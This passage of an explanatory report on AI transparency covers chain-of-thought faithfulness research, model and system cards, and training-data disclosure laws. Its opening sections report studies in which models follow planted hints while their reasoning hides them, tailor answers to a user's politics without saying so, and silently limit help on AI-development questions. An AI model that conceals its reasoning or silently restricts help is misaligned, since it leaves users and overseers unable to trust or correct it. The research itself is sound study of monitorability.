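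Anthropic published the best-known results in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In the other cases, the traces gave other reasons for the answer.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Another 2025 study, also cited by Barez and colleagues, reported 59% for DeepSeek R1. A later rerun on 30 models, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for R1. Researchers usually have a language model judge whether each trace mentions the hint, and in the rerun a newer judge model rated R1's traces as far more faithful than an older one did. Comparisons between models within one study are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

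The rerun used an automated research system built by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and included several 2026 models. Anthropic had stopped relying on the test, and had reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model used such hints "in some settings essentially not at all". In the rerun, every Claude model still followed hints, and Claude Fable 5 followed wrong hints more than any other Claude model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most of the 30 models and rarely mentioned them. Models whose weights anyone can download mentioned them most.

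All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 without the questions that a model could sometimes answer correctly unaided. The figures for correct hints come from few questions, but like those of Du and colleagues, they suggest that traces are least informative when the answer is right. A user who checks a few correct answers and finds the reasoning sensible has therefore learned little about how the model reached them.

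How hard the hint is to use makes a large difference. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models on science questions that each model could already answer. A simple hint stated the wrong answer in a block of data next to the question. A complex hint gave it as a calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C.

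With simple hints, all 11 models followed the hint without mentioning it more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints too, but its traces nearly always showed the working. The excess probably fell because models cannot do the sums in complex hints without writing them out, although Dhoot and colleagues note that some models may be less willing to follow a hint once they have to reason about it openly. Either way, a trace seems to be a better record of long calculations than of simple influences, such as a user's stated opinion.

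Dhoot and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo 3, through its training. After it had learned to imitate example answers, 43% of the traces that followed a hint concealed it. In some of the others, the model openly wrote that its own calculation gave C but that it would choose B because the data indicated B. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between pairs of answers, the model followed hints less often. But 57% of the traces that followed a hint now concealed it, and the model tended to rework the problem until it got the hinted answer.

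A planted answer is an artificial kind of influence. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to ordinary use, in which a chatbot can see a user's emails or notes. In one scenario, about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, this material suggests that the user is liberal or conservative. The researchers counted how often an answer that suited the user came with a reasoning trace in which the model openly decided to tailor it.

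All 15 models disclosed the influence of the user's preference on their answers less often when the material revealing it came from a software tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's own message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also disclosed the influence less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails than when a summary stated it. Some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, leaving no influence to disclose. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model already took a firm position without the material.

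The main objection to the hint test is that it treats an incomplete trace as an unfaithful one. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested three small models and found that at least 80% of the relevant traces did not mention the hint. They then replaced those traces with three dots. More than a fifth of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the traces had contributed to the answers even though they left out the hint.

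Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for each question. One model had about a 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in data or marked with black squares. This is a fair correction to the claim that traces are worthless, but a user reads one trace, not 16. If that trace omits the factor that decided the answer, calling it incomplete rather than unfaithful doesn't help the user.

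### What chatbot users see

Most users never see a model's full reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries. DeepSeek R1's full traces, however, are available.

A summary is also generated text, so information can be lost both when the model writes the trace and when the company shortens it. This complicates the hint results because the Redwood rerun had only summaries for all the GPT and Gemini models and for the newest Claude models. When a summary from GPT-5.6 leaves out a hint, outsiders cannot tell whether the full trace mentioned it. The same probably applies to Dhoot and colleagues' GPT-5.5 results. It makes no difference to the user where the omission happened, but a developer with the full trace may be able to learn more.

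Palod and colleagues also compared how traces and summaries affect users' trust, in an experiment covered later.

### Models that are interpretable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that, because of the weaknesses of post-hoc explanations, developers should use models that people can read directly for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque models afterwards. An explanation that matched the model in every case would amount to a copy of the model, and developers could use the copy instead. Any other explanation is wrong in at least some cases.

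Model A in the toy loan example, for instance, can be written as a short list: start with 40 points, add 20 for high income, 10 for low debt, and another 10 for having both. This produces all four scores exactly, so the bank would not have to change any decisions. The friend with high income and high debt could use the list to work out the correct score of 60, instead of being misled by the Shapley value of +25.

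Krishna and colleagues note that complex models often predict better than simple, readable ones, and that this is why post-hoc methods attract so much interest. Rudin disputes that this trade-off between readability and accuracy is general. When the data are a table of meaningful features, such as income and debt, simple models often do about as well. A bank can check whether the trade-off holds for its own loans by training both kinds of model and comparing their errors on the same past applicants.

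A model can be open to inspection and still be hard to read. For example, 30 features form 435 possible pairs, and a model could assign points to each pair. Keeping the list of points short while preserving accuracy takes extra work. A lender may also have commercial objections to publishing the list, because it would reveal the formula, which a counterfactual explanation does not.

For language, the reply is much stronger, because no readable model can do what current chatbots do. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to build one. In one study, researchers forced most of the connections inside a language model to zero, which made the remaining calculations easier to follow. But performance fell, and such a model would have to be impractically large at present to match an ordinary one. Even then, only a specialist with the right software could read it, and its traces could still be unfaithful,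 although the specialist would have a better chance of noticing.

Rudin's argument is therefore convincing for the loan score, where a readable model may lose little or no accuracy, but it offers no practical option for the chatbot that drafts the refusal letter.

### Unfaithful explanations that may still help

An explanation can be useful even if it scores low on a faithfulness test. Barez and colleagues describe a medical model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification is unfaithful, but a doctor can check it against the patient's symptoms and may catch a wrong diagnosis. Barez and colleagues also warn that such a justification could make doctors trust the model too much and hide systematic errors.

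Barez and colleagues defend faithfulness as a fair standard for models, even though people also give inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning. They argue that people who make important decisions can be questioned and their accounts compared with documents, while users often accept a model's reasoning trace without any such check. Researchers can also inspect the inside of a model in a way that nobody may inspect a person.

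How much faithfulness matters depends on what the user wants to do. The doctor wants to know whether the diagnosis is right, and a sound medical argument helps with that whether or not the model used it. But the refused loan applicant wants to know what the model used. If the bank names a plausible factor that played no part, the applicant may spend a year paying off a debt that did not affect the decision. Sun therefore treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities that need separate tests. Only an experiment with doctors can show whether the textbook justification leads them to catch more mistakes or to accept more of them.

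## What model cards and system cards contain

Model cards exist partly to tell users how often a model is wrong, which even a faithful explanation of one output doesn't show. A loan officer deciding whether to rely on a score needs that error rate, ideally for applicants like the one in question.

### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record, in nine sections, with every model they release. The last column summarises one of the paper's examples, the card for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

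| Section | What goes in it | Smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Suitable uses and users, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos, but not judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect results | Age, gender, skin type, camera, lighting |
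| Metrics | Measures of error, and the cut-off for a positive answer | Four error rates, at a cut-off of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | Test data, and the reasons for choosing them | Celebrity photos from a public dataset |
| Training data | The same details, where the developer can share them | Other photos from that dataset |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Errors by age, by gender and by both |
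| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them | The photos show public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | No results by skin type |

The smile detector missed a larger share of men's smiles than women's, and its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that it might suit an app that picks out fun moments, but perhaps not one with a diverse audience.

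Model cards were also meant to help people affected by a model seek remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that the format serves practitioners and regulators better than it serves those people.

### Why results by group matter

Suppose the card for the bank's scoring model reports 95% accuracy on 1,000 test cases, and a tenth of these are applicants under 25.

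| Applicants | Cases | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| 25 and over | 900 | 875 | 25 | 97.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

Applicants under 25 make up a tenth of the total but account for half of the mistakes, and the model is nine times as likely to misjudge them as older applicants. Yet if accuracy for the younger group dropped to 50%, no better than chance, overall accuracy would fall only from 95% to 92.5%. A loan officer who knows only the overall figure has good reason to follow the score almost every time, including for young applicants, for whom one score in four is wrong.

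Splitting the results by one characteristic at a time can also hide a problem. If a model is 95% accurate for young women and older men but 75% accurate for young men and older women, with 100 people in each of the four groups, its accuracy is 85% for women, men, young people and older people. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the point with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges noted that the company had hired many women and many Black people, but the women hired as secretaries were white and the Black people hired for its factories were men.

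Dividing test data into finer groups leaves fewer cases in each, so Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to give confidence intervals. With 100 cases, a measured accuracy of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 66% to 83%. With 20 cases, the range is from just over 50% to almost 90%. If a card reports many small groups without intervals, readers could therefore be alarmed or reassured by results that are due to chance.

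Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. The bank loses money when it lends to someone who doesn't repay, while a mistaken refusal hurts a reliable applicant. The original format includes separate rates for each kind of error and an explanation of which kinds the developer prioritized.

### From FactSheets to system cards

IBM researchers proposed a similar document, the FactSheet, in 2018. They took the idea from other industries, where suppliers declare that a product conforms to a standard. A FactSheet describes an AI service as sold to customers, and covers topics such as security as well as accuracy. The service may combine several models.

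System cards also describe more than a single model. OpenAI used the name in 2022 for a document on its image generator DALL·E 2, and again in 2023 for GPT-4. A few error rates describe a smile detector fairly well because it has only one task. The documents have grown so long mainly because a chatbot can write software, discuss symptoms or help plan a crime, and its developer has to test each separately.

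A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. It covers one large language model that the company releases in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The card has more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The June card for the previous version had 319, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

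These cards report tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. They also cover the model's possible welfare and its scores on standard tasks. The June card includes Vending-Bench, in which the model runs a simulated vending machine business.

An ordinary user could learn a few practical facts from the September card, for example that Fable 5.1 will not do some biology work that the underlying model could do. Someone who wants to know how often it misreads a loan contract would have to look for a test that resembles that task.

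The scores are also hard to translate into everyday risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 System Card* warns that the error rates in one set of safety tests "are not representative of average production traffic". The company built those tests from cases that its existing models handled poorly, so users will normally see fewer failures in everyday use than occurred in the tests.

OpenAI now also publishes a shorter document, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which condenses the full card into numbered findings. These are easier to read than the card, although one uses the term "Pareto improvement", which means getting better at one thing without getting worse at another. The same finding compares the model with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol. A parent learns that GPT-6 Astra applies limits for under-18s more consistently, but the finding gives no failure rate.

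Long documents can still benefit users who never open them, because experts read them. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would silently limit its help with some questions about AI development, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users could hardly have detected these limits from the answers alone. Willison (2026), who writes a widely read software blog, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Anthropic withdrew the policy after an outcry among researchers.

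### An audit of 32,111 cards

Most model cards are much shorter. The largest audit covers Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

| Section | Share of all cards | Share of cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
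|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained a model but seldom how well it worked. These figures come from a keyword search, which could count a section as filled in even if it contained very little. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections presented results, or about 4% of all cards. Those results generally covered the whole test set and were rarely broken down by group, although such breakdowns were central to the original proposal.

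The share of model cards with a training section was rising by 0.2% a week, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling, which widened the gap between them. Environmental sections were becoming more common, but about 85% of them were standard text that a model-building tool had inserted.

Even a limitations section may have little practical use. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of these sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is "not intended for production". A disclaimer may protect the developer but doesn't help users predict which outputs will be wrong.

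Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a detailed card affects how often a model is downloaded. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had almost no documentation. Each took about 40 minutes, so lack of time is a weak reason for leaving a popular model without one. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models and found a moderate increase, so people who choose models apparently respond to a good card. Downloads can't show whether the cards led them to choose better models, and most of these people are probably developers rather than users like the loan officer or the applicant.

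### What the largest developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies behind the best-known foundation models, which are large models that other products build on. Researchers from Stanford and other universities check 100 items, from the data and computing power that went into a model to its effects after release, and give the company a point for each one it discloses.

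Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the highest scores among ten companies ranged from 47 to 54 in the index's first edition, in 2023. The average score rose by 21 points to 58 in the next edition, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 points and OpenAI only one. The average fell to 40 in the latest edition, from December 2025, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

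Part of this fall is probably due to a harder test, because the researchers had added new items and new companies. IBM scored highest of the 13 companies, with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney scored only 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's article of the same title, xAI and Midjourney share no information about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

The length of a company's safety documents is a poor guide to how much it discloses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish some of the longest in the industry, but the large companies in their trade group, the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The paper suggests that major companies want to avoid very low scores but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

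Companies that sell only to other businesses disclose considerably more than the rest. Based on figures in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, they score about five times as many points on how they build their models, though the exact ratio is not reliable because there were only four such companies. A plausible reason for the difference is that business customers, unlike users of a free chatbot, can make documentation a condition of a contract.

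The Index counts disclosures without establishing whether they are true. A high score therefore shows that a company is open, but its model can still be unreliable. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* explains that seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers prepared the other six. The models in the latest edition, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, have since had several successors.

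### Legal duties to document models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring, to give instructions for use to the organisations that deploy them. The instructions cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. If the bank bought its scoring system, it would receive the instructions, but the refused applicant would have no right to them under this provision. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for this requirement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which for credit scoring could last until December 2027.

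Separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation that regulators can request, and must tell companies that build products on a model about its abilities and limits. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training content.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model. The report must include the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any restrictions on its use. The largest companies must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. Developers can put all this in a system card. The law is about disasters more than everyday mistakes, and a company can comply without giving error rates for any group of users.

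The American rule on health software came closer to the original model card. It covers predictive tools in certified patient-record software, such as those that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since January 2025, developers have had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each tool. These include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, its known risks and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

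The rule gave clinicians, but not patients, access to the source attributes. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), this information had to be in plain language and either on the screen or behind a link. But clinicians may not have come across it unprompted. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), the health department's technology office, ONC, advised them to tell managers and developers, "show me the source attributes!" A team that had made a short "Model Facts" label for a sepsis tool adapted it to cover the 31 attributes, as described in DIHI's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*.

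ONC proposed to "fully remove" this requirement in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The proposal would eliminate 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, according to a letter from the California Attorney General (2026).

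The HTI-5 final rule of 26 October 2026 eliminated only 14 certification criteria, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. But ONC did drop the model-card requirement, as Pennic (2026) confirms in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

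ONC's argument about clinical utility is serious, since a document that nobody reads cannot help patients. But the requirement had been in force for less than two years, and a lack of evidence that it helped does not show that it failed. Even if clinicians don't read the attributes, a hospital's specialists could use them to reject an unsuitable tool before any doctor sees its output. Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, although small ones will have less bargaining power.

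### What a card cannot guarantee

Developers generally write the cards for their own models. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its writer, and recommended outside audits as well.

Even an honest developer can make mistakes in a system card. In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that the company had trained the model on only the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, when it had also used the public test puzzles. The published scores came from a separate set not used in training, and Anthropic corrected the card, but outsiders had no practical way to find the error themselves.

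Cards also go out of date when models are updated. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a model that rates how toxic a comment is. The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The fifth did much better, so the first version's card would have misled anyone using the fifth.

System cards can now change within days of publication. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", an important caution that anyone who read the card on the first day would have missed. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists addenda for later models, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, so users need to know which model a product runs on and may need to read two documents about it.

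Many users deal with a product built on a model, and the product can behave quite differently from the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 automatically passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models if its safeguards flag them. Users can then learn little about the answer from test results for Fable 5.2. Developers also apply results from one product to another. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports an alignment assessment of Mythos 5 and infers that Fable 5 will be similar because the underlying model is the same.

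A bank that builds a customer chatbot on another company's model adds its own instructions, customer records and filters. The model's developer has never tested that combination, so the bank would need to test it and write its own card.

### Why developers withhold details

In the original proposal for model cards, Mitchell and colleagues did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted that some training data would be proprietary or covered by a confidentiality agreement. In those cases they asked for basic figures on which groups the data cover. In their own card for the toxicity model, they describe the training data as proprietary.

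Commercial rivalry is the reason companies give most openly for withholding information. When OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4 and the details of its training in 2023, it cited both competition and safety. The safety argument is that a full description could help others build or misuse a dangerous model. SB 53 similarly lets developers black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it.

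Privacy is a further reason. To report accuracy by ethnicity or health, a developer needs to know these details about the people in the test data, and individuals in small groups might be identifiable. Mitchell and colleagues suggest statistical techniques that protect the people in a test set, which would allow developers to publish results by group.

The commercial and safety arguments for withholding information are much stronger for training methods than for error rates. If a bank disclosed that its scoring model misjudges a quarter of applicants under 25, competitors couldn't use that figure to copy the model, and criminals could do little with it. Young applicants still have a reason to want the figure, and the bank has a reason to keep it private, because publishing it could lead to complaints and lawsuits against the bank.

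## What data provenance statements disclose

A model card can leave out most details of proprietary training data. But gaps and errors in that data carry over into the model, and the data may also contain other people's writing, photographs and personal details. Researchers have therefore designed separate documents to describe datasets. California and the EU now require public statements about the data used to train chatbots and similar systems.

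### What a full record would hold

Suppose the bank kept a complete record of the data behind its scoring model. The main entries might look like this.

| Entry | The bank's record |
|---|---|
| Source | Repayment histories of 200,000 borrowers, plus reports from a credit agency |
| Collection method and dates | Applications from 2014 to 2024; staff typed in incomes until 2019, and applicants have entered their own since then |
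| Processing | The bank left out refused applicants, because it never learned whether they would have repaid |
| Licence | The agency allows use in credit decisions but not resale |
| Consent | Borrowers agreed to a credit check, but before 2021 nobody told them about training a model |
| Personal data | The bank removed names but kept dates of birth and postcodes |

A refused applicant could learn most from the entry on processing, which shows that the model was trained only on data about people the bank accepted. Its scores are therefore less reliable for people unlike them.

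The best-known format for a data provenance statement is the datasheet. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet on its operating conditions and test results. They list more than 50 questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. If the data concern people, the dataset's creators must also state whether those people knew about the collection, consented to it, and can withdraw their consent.

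*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes a similar document for text and speech datasets. The document describes the variety of language, the people who wrote or spoke it, and the people who labelled it. "English" would be too broad an entry for the variety, since a system trained on American newspapers may misinterpret what Scottish teenagers write.

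Filling in a datasheet can expose unnoticed problems. In 2021 Bandy and Vincent wrote one for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books used in training early language models, including Google's BERT. They found that only 7,185 of its 11,038 books were unique, and that many carried copyright restrictions.

### Missing and mistaken licences

A dataset's licence sets out what others may do with it. Researchers and lawyers in the Data Provenance Initiative traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets, most of them used to adapt language models to particular tasks (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023). On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and the licence error rate was above 50%. On Hugging Face, 66% of the licences examined were in a different use category from the one the dataset's creator had chosen, often a more permissive one.

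The researchers went back to the original papers and web pages and reduced the share without a licence to about 30%, so much of the missing information had been lost as people copied and repackaged the data. A company that relies on a hosting site can unknowingly repeat a mistaken licence. Even a correct licence may cover only the compiler's work, while the people who wrote the texts keep their own rights.

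Websites can also change their permissions after a dataset is released. Many use a file called robots.txt to specify what crawlers, programs that copy pages automatically, may take. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 websites and found that, within a year, new restrictions had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and 28% of the text from C4's most important and actively maintained sources. Whether a developer complied with a site's restrictions can therefore depend on when it copied the pages.

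### California's 12 items

AB 2013, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the law, intended it to help consumers "better evaluate if they have confidence in the AI system or service". The law would cover a chatbot that drafts a bank's refusal letter, but not a model that only calculates a loan score.

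The law, available in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists 12 items, including how the datasets further the system's purpose. Two companies address this item in terms that would fit almost any dataset. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* says that data help its systems "better understand human language and the world", and Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) refers to a mission of uniting "emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)" in its models.

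The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic on the other 11 items. It gives Anthropic's answers as described in two sources, the law firm Goodwin's comparison, *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), and Johnston's critical review, *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* Tokens are the words or parts of words that a model divides text into. Aggregate consumer information describes groups of consumers, and synthetic data come from an AI model.

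| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, trainers and researchers | Public web pages, outside suppliers, users and human evaluators |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens | Billions of tokens |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and video | Text, images, human preferences, and safety and adversarial data |
| Protected by copyright, trademark or patent | Some may be under copyright; some is in the public domain | Some may be protected; some is in the public domain |
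| Bought or licensed | Partners provide access to some data | Some data come through commercial arrangements |
| Personal information | Some data may include it | Present "incidentally" in web data |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it | Possibly, if the sources contain it |
| Cleaning and processing | Various techniques, including steps to reduce personal information | Tools to obscure sensitive data, among others |
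| Collection period | From about 2018, still continuing | Depends on the model; refers readers to its card |
| First use | 2021 | No date |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

Users learn that their conversations may become training data and that they have some control over this. Most of the other answers are too general to distinguish one company's data from the other's. Goodwin notes that neither company names a single dataset. Inflection is a little more direct about licensing and states that it uses licensed datasets. It also uses "synthetic distilled data", which usually means the output of another, stronger model, but its list of sources does not name that model or the licensors.

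Some of the more specific answers are puzzling. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so Anthropic's "billions" is probably too low by a factor of thousands. OpenAI says it first used its datasets in 2021, but it released GPT-3 in 2020. The 2021 date presumably refers only to systems the law covers, those released since January 2022, but OpenAI does not explain this. Anthropic refers readers to its model cards, but Johnston found no collection period in the one for Claude Opus 4.7, the newest public model at the time.

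Johnston also argues that Anthropic left out a major source. In 2024 it hired a specialist to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, and a lawsuit revealed that it had downloaded pirated books. The statement mentions neither. Johnston assumes that these books were used to train models covered by the law, but the hiring and the downloads do not prove this. If they were, a reader who saw only "publicly available" data and commercial suppliers would have a badly incomplete picture. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's statement may be the best among its peers.

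The lack of detail is partly the legislature's choice. An earlier version of the bill required a "description of each dataset", according to the law firm ECJ, but lawmakers replaced this with a high-level summary. The law does not define how much detail the summary needs. It also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

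### The EU's summary of training content

The EU requires a public summary of training content for every general-purpose AI model, including free and open-source ones, and unlike California, it provides a form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for general facts about the data, a list of sources, and an account of how the developer handles opt-outs and illegal content. The summary must cover every stage of training.

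OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's September release, shows what such a form can contain.

| What the form requires | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Amount of data | The top band in each case: over 10 trillion tokens, over 1 billion images, and over 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Names of large public datasets | Common Crawl, for text |
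| Whether rightsholders have licensed data commercially | "Other", with a note about broad partnerships |
| Private data from other third parties | Yes, from a range of fields, with no names |
| Crawler and dates | GPTBot, from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| The top 10% of crawled sites, by amount of content | Kinds of site, such as patent collections and government resources |
| User data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs |
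| AI-generated data | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models |
| Other sources | Examples of professional work, made by experienced professionals |
| Respect for opt-outs | A crawler designed to follow robots.txt |
| Removal of illegal content | Screening that may include keyword rules and automated classifiers |

This is considerably more than OpenAI tells Californians. Publishers can learn the crawler's name and block it, and anyone can see which earlier models generated training material. The Commission's form offers only "yes" and "no" on licensing, though, and OpenAI added a third box.

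On the question about users, OpenAI ticks "no" for data from interactions with the model itself, as expected for a model that had not yet been released. It ticks "yes" for data from its other products, which include ChatGPT. A reader who stopped at the "no" could wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on people's chats.

The most important gap is the list of websites. A company that took content from a million sites would have to name 100,000 of them, and small companies would have to name fewer, but OpenAI names none. The Commission's notice describes the list as a summary in "narrative form", which gives companies some room to argue that they needn't name sites, but the form clearly calls for domain names and suggests attaching a file.

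The size bands also reveal little. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range, and the top band has no upper limit. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared 11 entries and found a small open model with three billion parameters (weights) in the same top band as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The answers on sources distinguished the models better. Apertus, a Swiss model, used only public datasets, while OpenAI, Meta and xAI used all six kinds of source listed on the form.

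The Commission limited the form to protect trade secrets. Companies do not have to disclose the exact mix of their data or identify individual works. For data licensed by rightsholders, they need only state that such agreements exist and whether they cover text, images or other media. The Commission reasons that these rightsholders already know about their own contracts. That is reasonable for the rightsholders, but it gives users no further information about the licensed data.

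AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, graded the published summaries for transparency and usefulness in *GPAI Training Transparency*. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5.1 gets a C and a D+. Two small models from the French company Pleias get an A+ on both, so the form allows good answers. AIAL found 80 summaries and judged that another 46 models lacked one. Those 46 include GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna.

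AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that none of the summaries available in August named the specific websites the developer had crawled. Most developers had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which of its dated versions, so outsiders could not look up the pages. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its documents on the model.

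The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. AIAL adds that the office is investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market before August 2025, so a missing summary is not always a breach.

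### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the law takes its property by exposing trade secrets, forces it to speak, and is too vague.

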